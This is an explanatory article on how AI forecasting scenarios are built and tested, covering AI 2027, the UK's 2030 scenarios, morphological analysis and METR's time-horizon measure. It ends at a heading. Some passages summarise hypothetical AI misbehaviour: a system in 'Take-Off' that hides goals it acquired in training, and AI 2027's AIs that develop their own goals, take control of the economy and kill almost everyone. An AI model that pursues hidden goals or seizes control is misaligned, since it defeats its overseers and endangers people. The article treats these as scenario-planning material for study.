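# How AI forecasting scenarios are built, compared and tested

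## What an AI scenario is and what it is used for

An AI scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence might develop over a stated period, usually a few years to a few decades. Its parts must be consistent with each other. For example, if a company in the scenario trains a much larger model in 2027, the writer must also explain where the chips, electricity and money come from and how rivals and governments respond. Civil servants use scenarios to test policies before adopting them, and researchers use them to describe what they expect to happen or think should happen. Some authors give their scenario a probability, though many deliberately don't.

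### Scenario, forecast and projection

A forecast is narrower than a scenario. It is a claim about what will happen, with a date and a probability or range, that can be checked against the outcome. A projection is the output of a model run on stated assumptions, which the person running it need not believe.

One milestone can appear in all three forms. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, uses the name Automated Coder (AC) for an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario that passes through something like this point. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain spends 2026 using AI to speed up its own research, and over 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task.

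The projection came in December, with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, entered his own estimates for the model's parameters, and the model returned a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. His own forecast was later, mid-2032, because he suspected the model had undiscovered mistakes and because it makes no separate allowance for a shortage of training data.

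If investment in chips collapsed next year, the projection would still be correct as a calculation, because the failure would lie in one of its assumptions. Lifland's forecast doesn't depend on that assumption being granted, so an error caused by the collapse would count against it. His adjustments to the model's dates are not always cautious. He expects AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a later milestone, to arrive a year and a half earlier than the model does, which leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

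### From war planning to the dated AI narrative

Herman Kahn brought the word "scenario" into planning from film and theatre. At the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, he wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might begin and escalate. No such war had happened, so strategists had no record to calculate odds from, but they could use a detailed sequence of events to see which decisions mattered. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell adapted the method for business. Before the oil shock of 1973, they gave managers several contrasting futures to plan against, including one in which the oil price rose sharply.

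Most AI scenarios grew out of one of these two habits. The dated AI narrative, which describes events year by year and makes specific predictions, starts with "What 2026 Looks Like", which Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021 and wrote almost entirely from intuition. He later worked at OpenAI and then led the writing of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project says he foresaw chain-of-thought (models that write out their reasoning before they answer), heavier use of computing power when models answer, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. It also concedes that he got many things wrong. The group is judging one of its own founders, but the piece appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, so hindsight cannot explain the correct predictions.

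### Predicting, planning and recommending

The stated goal of *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy," so it should be tested against events, but a single pass or fail for the whole scenario would be unfair. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, and that vaguer statements are more likely to be true. Twenty independent claims, each 90% likely, have only about a 12% chance of all coming true. A grader learns more by scoring the claims one at a time, or by measuring how fast events are moving along the predicted path. The second method gives a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put it at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The team said it was more confident about 2025 and 2026, where the scenario relies on extrapolated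 trends, than about 2027, when it thought changes could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. Errors in the earlier years should therefore count more against the scenario.

Other scenarios are built for planning. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five. Officials and outside experts built them by combining six critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter a great deal to the outcome and are hard to predict. In "Slow Burn", AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030, adoption stays limited and security measures contain most harms. "Open Frontier" has the same slow technical progress, but many more people lose their jobs and security measures are less effective. At the other extreme, in "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems (those that do not act as intended)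 pose severe risks. The report gives no likelihoods and leaves out any UK government intervention so that departments can add their own policies and explore the effects.

A department designing a retraining scheme for office workers can test it against each of the five scenarios and find those in which the money runs out or the new jobs do not exist. A mild 2030 would not refute "Take-Off", which describes a possibility to prepare for. The set would fail as a planning tool if its scenarios were incoherent, if they were too similar to help tell a good policy from a bad one, or if 2030 brought something important that none of them included.

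The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios, so hardly any outcome could count against the set, but for the same reason nobody should cite a scenario from it as evidence that the outcome is likely. The office also hopes that departments will share the set as a baseline. A baseline, or reference scenario, is one against which people measure other scenarios or other analysts, and it need not be the most likely one. The office's key findings, however, include forecasts that events can check, such as that a few large companies will still dominate frontier AI towards 2030.

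The AI Futures Project changed purpose in July 2026, when it released a proposal to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans, to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *AI 2040* calls the scenario, titled "Plan A", "a recommendation, not a prediction". Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* sums it up as an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI jointly, so that neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the two governments act, so the change in title from *AI 2027* to *AI 2040* does not mean that the group pushed its expected date back by thirteen years.

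If they ignore the plan, it has failed to persuade them, but that doesn't make it wrong. Useful objections are about whether anyone could carry it out and whether the result would be better than the alternatives. One reader raised such an objection in a comment under the announcement. He argued that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would simply take over the AI companies, and that the plan left out this possibility. The 2030 date can also be challenged on factual grounds, which matters because much of the plan's urgency depends on it.

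### The most likely year and the median date

The authors judged 2027 to be the most likely single year, but many readers took it as the date by which the authors expected the event. These two dates can be far apart. The table below illustrates this with invented odds for the arrival of an AI milestone.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 15% | 33% |
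| 2029 | 12% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% (1% a year) | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but a person with these beliefs still thinks there is an 82% chance that the milestone will not arrive that year. The median, the date by which the running total of probability reaches 50%, is in the middle of 2030. Distributions of AI dates are usually skewed towards later dates in this way, because an arrival cannot come earlier than today but can be delayed without limit. In December 2025, for example, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. His 50% date is five years after his 10% date, but more than fifty years before his 90% date.

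In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland listed articles from the winter of 2025–26, in the Guardian, the Independent and elsewhere, that compared the old mode of 2027 with newer medians or model outputs and reported the whole difference as a change of mind. The actual change was smaller. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group takes to mean AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2028. In January 2026 it was December 2030, about two and a half years later. Counting from 2027 adds a year from an earlier revision, because he had already moved his median from 2027 to 2028 by February 2025, before *AI 2027* came out. Lifland admitted that the group had not reported its old medians prominently.

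He also warned that a third number can be mistaken for the median forecast. If a modeller sets every parameter to its median value and runs the model once, the resulting date can differ significantly from the median of thousands of runs with randomly drawn parameters.

### Measures and milestones

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised this measure because models soon score near the top of ordinary tests, and the next test has a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the method in plain language. METR pooled three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours, and used human completion time as the common scale of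 difficulty. It then estimated the task length at which each model's success rate falls to a given level, such as 50%.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first measured the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80%. Neither figure is how long the model itself works, and the tasks are mostly software tasks, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do any five-hour job.

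Uplift can mean how many times faster people work because of AI, or how many times faster research advances. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers a METR report of 5 November 2026 that gives a figure for each. Staff at Anthropic who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gathered the first figure from informal polls and interviews, and people may well overstate how much AI helps them. But even accurate self-reports could exceed the second figure, since a researcher who writes code in minutes still has to wait for experiments to run.

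Two further studies show how much depends on the exact quantity being measured. METR (2026) asked survey respondents to separate the speed that AI adds from the value it adds. For example, an engineer with AI may build in an hour a tool that would once have taken a week, but that nobody would have missed. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and inferred that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that code quality had not changed, and noted that colleagues at METR disagreed with him.

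*AI 2027* uses its own measure of how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take but excludes growth in computing power, to which *AI 2027* attributes about half of all progress. By that split, a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by only about 25%.

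Effective compute joins the two halves. It is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms:

effective compute = training computation × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

If a company trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, using methods that need a quarter of the computation the base year's methods needed for the same capability, the effective compute is 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The weakness of this measure is that someone has to choose how to measure capability before calculating the efficiency, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges.

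With an Automated Coder, people may still have to decide which experiments are worth running. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) makes that judgement too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Both definitions depend on a choice that no company is likely to face in so pure a form, so outsiders will have to infer what a company would choose.

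### Why AI forecasts are hard to check

Forecasters of advanced AI have almost no resolved forecasts to learn from, whereas weather forecasters can compare thousands of forecasts with the next day's weather. As a result, nobody can yet show from a long record that one method of predicting when AGI will arrive is more accurate than another. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Most later forecasts of AGI are still unresolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists this shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

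Forecast dates also depend on how the milestone is defined. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap comes from the wording and from the extra time respondents allow for deployment. RAND, whose report gives these dates, disclosed that language models did the primary drafting under human direction and fact-checking, but the AI Futures Project cites the same dates. The AI Futures Project has also changed its own milestones. The forecasts published with *AI 2027* were for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger system than the Automated Coder it now uses as a milestone, so the old and new dates are not exactly comparable. Forecasters would still disagree even with perfect definitions, since, as Sarma and colleagues observe, people with similar training and the same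 data reach very different conclusions. Progress then depends on finding a crux, a question whose answer would noticeably narrow their disagreement.

The subject of these forecasts keeps changing. Leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years of release, and expectations can change even faster. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that this had happened, and all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of this change but still put the chance below 50%.

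Even the end of 2027 may not settle that disagreement, because the group's forecast is a conditional forecast, one that applies only if an assumption holds. Here the assumption is that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Anthropic's chief executive had already called for such a slowdown, with the support of several rivals. If the companies or their governments do slow development that much, 2027 could end without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the forecast would still be untested.

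## Building a set of contrasting scenarios from the main uncertainties

To build a set of planning scenarios, analysts list the forces that could shape the outcome, pick out the critical uncertainties and define the two ends of a scale for each. They then rule out combinations of outcomes that could not occur together, select a handful of the rest and write a narrative for each. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) did this in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts, and published a new set in June 2026.

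### Choosing the uncertainties and defining their ends

The first list of drivers is usually too long. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began its *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* with 25 drivers and kept nine. It wanted each to matter for major decisions and to be as causally independent of the others as possible. It dropped a global economic crisis because that would matter mainly by reducing the money available for larger models, and job losses because they depend largely on what AI can do.

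GO-Science, by contrast, separated job losses from AI adoption. In 2023 it used five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. "Use" covered both how widely people adopted AI and what happened to their work. In 2026, after comments from reviewers, it made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty. This makes it easier to describe a country where most firms use AI but few people lose their jobs, and one of the new scenarios comes close to that. The drawback is that the axes now overlap, since mass displacement requires wide adoption. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, defends such overlaps, arguing that when different groups see a policy problem differently, planners need to find the contradictions between their categories.

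Each axis in the 2026 set runs from 1, the lowest outcome that the office considered plausible for 2030, to 5, the highest. A 1 for capability still means AI far better than that of mid-2026, so the set has no scenario in which AI fails to improve.

The Centre for Future Generations used yes-or-no questions with thresholds instead. For "Automated AI R&D", for example, the answer is yes if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. Outsiders can check a threshold more easily than a score of 3 out of 5, but a twofold speed-up counts the same as no speed-up.

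### Removing combinations that cannot occur together

General morphological analysis is a way of searching every combination of the chosen factors without reading them all. Six axes with five levels each give:

5⁶ = 15,625 combinations

6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs of axes

15 × 5 × 5 = 375 judgements about pairs of levels

At one minute each, reviewing all the combinations would take about 260 hours, compared with just over six for the pairs. Checking pairs works because if two levels cannot coexist, every combination containing both can be eliminated.

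An analyst can check whether pairs of levels are consistent, for example on the 2026 axes for adoption and labour displacement. At adoption level 1, people use AI regularly but mostly for certain tasks and in certain sectors, with tight limits on its autonomy. At displacement level 5, AI replaces large numbers of workers and few new roles appear. An analyst who judges that these cannot both be true rules out one of the 25 possible pairs. Because the other four axes can still take any value, this removes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 4% of the total. Adoption 1 with displacement 3 is harder to rule out, because heavy use in a few sectors could still cost many jobs, so the analyst should probably keep it. Ritchey (2022) writes in *General Morphological Analysis* that a full round of such checks usually removes 90% or even 99% of combinations.

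The reasons for crossing out a pair matter as much as the number of pairs removed. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, building only in the largest cities contradicted equal shelter quality for everyone, whatever the facts about bombs. The adoption example rests on a belief about how labour markets work, which could be wrong. Ritchey also allows analysts to remove pairs they consider undesirable, provided they label those removals clearly. This is risky in a set of scenarios used for planning, because an unwelcome combination may be the one a department needs to prepare for.

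Analysts can also rule out too many pairs. Suppose someone rules out low capability with high displacement because weak AI attracts few users and AI with few users replaces few workers. The matrix already covers those two links in its capability-adoption and adoption-displacement pairs. Ruling out the extra pair would also exclude a scenario in which mediocre but very cheap AI spreads everywhere and replaces many workers. Ritchey therefore advises checking whether the connection in each pair is direct.

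Pairwise checks miss contradictions that appear only when three factors are combined. For example, limited AI could cause mass job displacement if nearly every firm adopted it, and moderate adoption could do so if the AI were highly capable. Limited AI with moderate adoption is also possible. All three pairs therefore pass, although limited AI, moderate adoption and mass job displacement make little sense together. Checking every triplet on six five-level axes would take 2,500 judgements, and in practice analysts test only the triplets they suspect are contradictory.

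The Centre for Future Generations found one such triplet. It ruled out scenarios that combined a developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors with an American lead over China of less than a year, unless they also included a multilateral agreement. The first two conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is an American company, but not if it is an international consortium set up under an agreement. However, a Chinese company could also be a year ahead of everyone, which would satisfy both conditions as the centre worded them, so the exclusion depends on the unstated assumption that the United States is in front.

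A consistency matrix also omits how strongly one factor influences another, which a related method, cross-impact balance analysis, includes. In Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025), researchers scored the influences among 45 possible states of 11 factors, then used software to add up the scores and find the few of 4.05 million combinations that could persist over the long term. Keeping only lasting combinations suits a study of the world in 2040. For AI in 2030, it could exclude cases that matter, because a government may have to act during an unstable transition.

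### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

In 2023 GO-Science combined only the two extremes of each of its five axes, which gave 32 combinations. Pairwise checking saves no work at this size, because ten pairs of axes with four cells each require 40 judgements, more than the number of combinations. Its advantage is that each combination is removed for a specific reason that others can dispute. The office's checks left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

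The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) then moved the scenarios away from the extremes as it wrote them. In its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which includes the 2023 set, "AI Disappoints" scores 1 for capability but 4 for safety and 3 for cooperation. The office deliberately left out any largely favourable future because it wanted every scenario to contain problems for policymakers to solve. It also acknowledged that it had worked quickly to be ready for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit and might have missed some evidence or perspectives.

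For the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science updated the evidence, rewrote the narratives and tested them in workshops and peer review. It does not describe a second round of elimination and voting. Four of the five scenarios are based on scenarios from the earlier set. The new axes define the 15,625 combinations, but the office did not report searching them.

### The five UK scenarios for 2030

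The scores below come from the narratives. A high score can be bad, as with displacement, where a 5 means that AI mainly replaces workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
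| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

They should be read loosely. An annex to the same report puts Slow Burn's access score at 2 rather than 3.

The scenarios fall into three capability trajectories. In the first, which includes Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, it slows because of shortages of computing power and good data and the limits of current model designs. An AI market correction drags on UK growth without causing a recession, and firms adopt AI about as gradually as they adopted electricity in the early 20th century. Even so, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. In Open Frontier, progress slows because geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly catch up with the best private ones. Businesses get cheap AI, but so do criminals and hostile states, who can use it to automate cyber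 campaigns lasting weeks. Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe.

In the second trajectory, progress continues at its current rate, and by about 2030 AI can do most of what a remote worker does. Its two scenarios start from the same technology but reach opposite economic results. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mainly use AI to produce more, unemployment stays stable and real wages grow at a pace last seen in the 2000s. Dangerous incidents have pushed allied countries to agree on safety standards, although nobody can fully confirm who is complying. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the leading systems, and most firms automate jobs people can do remotely. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. The resulting fall in consumer spending cancels nearly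 all of the growth AI should have brought, and much of the profit goes abroad.

Take-Off is the only scenario in the third trajectory. Automated research speeds up AI development, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at almost everything. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls these systems, and the public gets versions about six months behind. The best system has acquired hidden goals during training, which its operators fail to notice while they race against China. The economy grows at rates last seen in the post-war boom, but most of the gains go to people who own assets, and unemployment rises above recession levels.

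Each pair of scenarios with equal AI capability works like a controlled comparison. If a department's policy succeeds in Augmented Growth but fails in Transformation Economy, the department can rule out AI capability as the cause. But if a policy fails in Take-Off, the cause could be the extreme capability or the hidden goals, and no other scenario in the set separates the two.

### Smaller and larger sets

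Many planners use far fewer factors. *Definitions of 12 Essential Futures Tools and the Scenario Planning Framework* includes the two-by-two matrix, which combines two critical uncertainties, each with two contrasting outcomes. Each of the four combinations is a scenario, so planners don't have to remove or vote on any, and the set is small enough for a minister to remember after one meeting.

The weakness of a two-by-two is that it ignores differences outside its two axes. Suppose a team had sensibly chosen capability and security as the axes for AI in 2030. Augmented Growth, at 3 and 5, and Transformation Economy, at 3 and 4, would probably become one scenario, and the team would lose the contrast between stable employment and mass unemployment. A two-by-two works well when two factors dominate a decision, but it is too small for a set of scenarios that many departments will use.

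Larger sets of uncertainties are harder to reason about. Katzke (2024), in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, estimates that people can reason directly about four to six factors at most. He describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield, whose five variables produced 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield examined the variables one at a time, so they could not see how the variables interact. In Katzke's example, AGI arriving in 20 years might seem better than in five when timing is considered alone, but an earlier arrival might be preferable if making AI safe turned out to be easy.

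The Centre for Future Generations started with the 512 possible combinations of answers to its nine yes-or-no questions. It removed combinations containing certain pairs or triplets of answers, grouped the rest into about ten typical futures, and drafted each year by year. Scenarios with the same early history share their opening text until an event separates them, so readers can see what each event leads to. The GO-Science narratives are less useful for this because they mostly describe how things stand in 2030. The centre then took comments from 20 experts, none directly affiliated with industry. It had assumed, for example, that an arms race between the United States and China would end in open conflict. Reviewers suggested that a long standoff was also plausible, and the published version includes both endings.

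The centre also estimated how fast the computation used in the largest training runs would grow, from an initial 2.5 times a year in its slowest group of scenarios to 3.5 times in its fastest. These numbers make the stories easier to compare but no more likely to be true, because the centre derived the numbers from the stories.

### Should planning scenarios have probabilities?

Neither the Government Office for Science nor the centre assigns probabilities to its scenarios. Staff at the office argue that under deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, calculating probabilities will not resolve the uncertainty. The centre considered adding likelihoods but decided that policymakers would learn more by taking each future seriously and studying the decisions that lead to it. Leaving out probabilities also prevents officials from skipping a scenario such as Take-Off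 because it has only a 5% chance.

Probabilities for whole narratives would also be hard to interpret, because each narrative combines dozens of claims. The UK scenarios can overlap, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%.

But readers form their own estimates of likelihood anyway. Two of the five UK scenarios involve slow progress, which someone could easily read as a 40% chance. The office calls its second trajectory a continuation of current trends, which makes it look like the expected case. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set, it treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which it considered the most relevant for testing its policies. That may have been reasonable, but in effect the department gave slow progress no weight without having to defend a probability.

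Leaving out probabilities can also make a scenario seem less likely than it is. For its fastest scenario, the Centre for Future Generations assumed that AI would score 1.21 by the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research tasks. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was the same. On this measure, the most extreme scenario in the set matched what forecasters expected, though a reader would naturally take it for an outlier. A match on one benchmark in one year is weak evidence about the later parts of the scenario, but the comparison belongs beside the scenario, not only in an appendix.

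Katzke makes the main argument for adding probabilities. Ideally a strategy would work in every scenario, but most work in some and fail in others, so the planner has to decide which scenarios are more likely. Suppose a contingency plan costs £50 million and would save £1 billion in Take-Off and nothing otherwise. On average it pays for itself if the chance of something like Take-Off is above 5%. A department that refuses to estimate that chance still has to decide whether to buy the plan, and in doing so it implicitly bets on whether the chance is above 5%.

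The best reply is that the estimates would be poor. Katzke himself cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament in which Metaculus forecasters only narrowly beat chance on questions about AI progress, though they did better in an analysis of other AI questions. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues noted in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that little effort had gone into forecasting the relative likelihood of different advanced AI futures. Still, the contingency plan doesn't require a precise estimate. An official who puts the chance at 10% and one who puts it at 40% should both adopt it.

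The critics seem right where money is at stake, and the office could address their concern by publishing a probability range for each of its three trajectories (slower, continuing and faster progress) and saying whose judgement it was. The trajectories would come close to covering every case without overlap if the office defined the boundaries between them. The narratives could stay as they are, without probabilities of their own. In a workshop meant to broaden people's thinking, the facilitator could hold the ranges back until the end.

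### How a set goes wrong

When a set of scenarios has a pleasant one in the middle, readers tend to settle on it. Augmented Growth is third of five, has the middle score for capability and includes an economic boom. GO-Science added it to balance risks and opportunities, a fair response to a 2023 set with no favourable future in it. But its scores for security and cooperation are the highest possible, even though GO-Science describes international cooperation on AI governance as increasingly fragmented. A department that plans around this scenario is counting on an unusually good outcome. Reading it alongside Transformation Economy is the best protection against settling on it.

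A set can also fail because its scenarios differ mainly in mood, with one gloomy and another hopeful, while a policy would perform the same in both. A rough test is to add up the differences between two scenarios' scores. The closest pair in the 2026 set is Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which are 8 points apart out of a possible 24, while Slow Burn and Take-Off are 17 apart. Whether a set is varied enough also depends on which department is using it. For someone designing a retraining scheme, Transformation Economy and Take-Off are even more alike than their scores suggest, because in both narratives remote work is automated suddenly and half of displaced workers find new jobs. They differ more for the finance ministry, because growth falls in one and rises sharply in the other.

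Voting and statistical methods can both eliminate extreme scenarios. When experts vote for five combinations out of 13, one that a quarter of them consider vital can easily come sixth and be dropped. Katzke describes how Kilian and colleagues reduced more than 15 million combinations to four scenarios by finding clusters in experts' forecasts. A future that only a few of those experts expected would not form a cluster, so it would be left out.

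Scenarios can also be lost when they are merged. In the 2023 set, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" both scored 5 for capability. GO-Science combined them into Take-Off because their themes overlapped, and both involved AI that people could not fully control or evaluate. On the published scores, however, they were the second most different of the ten possible pairs. In the first, powerful open models were available to everyone but people made little use of them. In the second, a few companies held powerful and fairly safe systems that were in use almost everywhere. Take-Off has restricted access, wide use and very poor security. The new set therefore has no scenario in which extremely capable AI is openly available, little used or reasonably safe. GO-Science acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption, so a department that cares about that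 case has good grounds to write a scenario for it.

Some omissions favour one side of a policy argument. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It did not consider these futures unlikely, but it thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. A regulator who used the set to test a ban on open models would see the harm the ban might prevent but few of the benefits it would take away. Before voting on scenarios or merging them, a team can reserve one place for the combination in which the policy under test would do worst, and another for the one that would make the policy unnecessary.

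## Writing a single dated scenario step by step

Someone writing a single dated scenario writes what happens first, asks what would probably follow, and continues until the story ends, whereas government planners started with a grid of possible outcomes and chose a few combinations to write up. *AI 2027* is a useful example because its authors have explained how they drafted it, which parts they calculated and which they guessed.

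### One period after another

Lifland told AXRP that he wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo. The authors wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each later period in order until the end. According to the AI Futures Project, they then scrapped the result and repeated the process. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and in technical work.

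The events of 2026 in AI 2027 show how writing in order lets each event follow from earlier ones. Early that year, OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithmic research 50% faster. This raises the value of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because a thief could now speed up its own research by almost as much. The next question was how well a company of about 3,000 people would guard the file, and AI 2027 assumes that it could not keep out a determined state. By the middle of the year, China's leaders are debating whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one, since they may get only one chance. The theft comes in early 2027 and keeps China close behind, which makes it hard for OpenBrain to stop when its AI shows signs of having its own goals.

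Writing the scenario step by step meant explaining why the United States and China would race, rather than just asserting that they would. The cause in this scenario is a theft, and a reader who thinks the theft would fail can work out which later events depend on it.

Kokotajlo has called the discarded version a "practice scenario". It used a simplified form of an existing model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating research to far surpassing humans. By the second attempt, the team had done more modelling of its own and used it to choose the milestones. Writers who finish a first draft can also see where their story leads, then go back and add whatever the later chapters need.

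The authors say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. That is hard to verify. They had spent years worrying about AI takeover, so it may have seemed the natural next step even if they weren't aiming for it.

### Why there are two endings

In the first ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, its AIs gain control of the economy, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. The authors then wanted a more hopeful ending that started from roughly the same premises. They went back to late 2027, when a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down, and wrote what might follow from the opposite vote. In this ending, OpenBrain slows for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and ends up with systems that do what people intend.

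Lifland gave AXRP two main reasons for including this branch, even though the team thought the race was more likely. They wanted to know what success would look like, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

The vote doesn't account for the whole difference between the two branches, even though they share a history. Lifland agreed that in the good ending humanity is luckier than it should expect to be at several points. For example, a slowdown of a few months happens to be enough, though the company can't be sure of that when it resumes.

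The team tried for a while to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but could not find international politics that made it believable. The failure reflects their assumptions more than the world, since a writer with a different view of Washington or Beijing might have succeeded, but it did help them identify the problem they had not solved.

### What a tabletop exercise adds

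The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, games where each player plays a government, a company or some other party and decides what it does next. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, a session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 people. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it.

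A person writing a scenario alone controls every side, and can easily make China wait while the Americans hold a meeting because the next scene depends on that meeting. In an exercise, someone else plays China and has no reason to wait. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that exercises therefore produce stories roughly "in equilibrium", in which no party has overlooked an obviously better move.

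The exercises also reach very different outcomes from the same starting position. Most games end with superintelligence, and all include cyberattacks. In some, governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to world war.

These results are not reliable estimates of probability. If war broke out in three of 25 games, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of war would run from about 3% to 31%, even if the games were independent random samples of the future. They are not random samples, because the same group designed all of them and every game began from the same position. For instance, the games can't test whether China would succeed in stealing the model, because the theft has already happened when play begins. The authors chose April 2027 as the last moment at which they felt anywhere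 close to a robust prediction, so the games informed the part of the story with the least other evidence.

One reader of *Scenario Scrutiny* objected that real governments often act on pride or impulse, and gave American tariffs as an example. Human players can also act this way, but only if they think of it.

### A workshop for comparing scenarios

Lifland also helped run a workshop in which each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, and then reviewed and revised it in a group of three. To guide the discussion, the organisers asked each reader to suppose that a colleague's scenario had come true up to a given stage. Under that assumption, readers gave their own median date for superintelligence, the chance that humans would lose control, and the chance of a good future.

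Suppose a reader expects superintelligence in 2045, and the second stage of a colleague's scenario has AI writing nearly all software by 2027. If the reader would change her forecast to 2032 once that happened, the two mostly disagree about how soon AI will automate coding. If she would stay at 2045, she thinks most of the work needed to reach superintelligence would still remain after coding is automated, and they should discuss the later stages instead.

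Nearly all of the 23 people who returned a feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of their time, though they generally valued the writing more than the discussion. When Romeo Dean, another author of *AI 2027*, helped run a version for a student group, the organisers dropped the questions about other participants' scenarios and thought this improved the workshop. They also added forecasts of seven benchmarks, which were too many for the time available. These impressions come from people who chose to attend, but they suggest that a team with only an afternoon should spend most of it writing.

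A template for a still shorter version, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, allows 75 minutes, with 35 for the run-up to AGI and 40 for what follows. The writer is meant to give a best guess in as much detail as possible, with the warning that any forecast this specific will "inevitably be inaccurate".

### How much of the story came from the research

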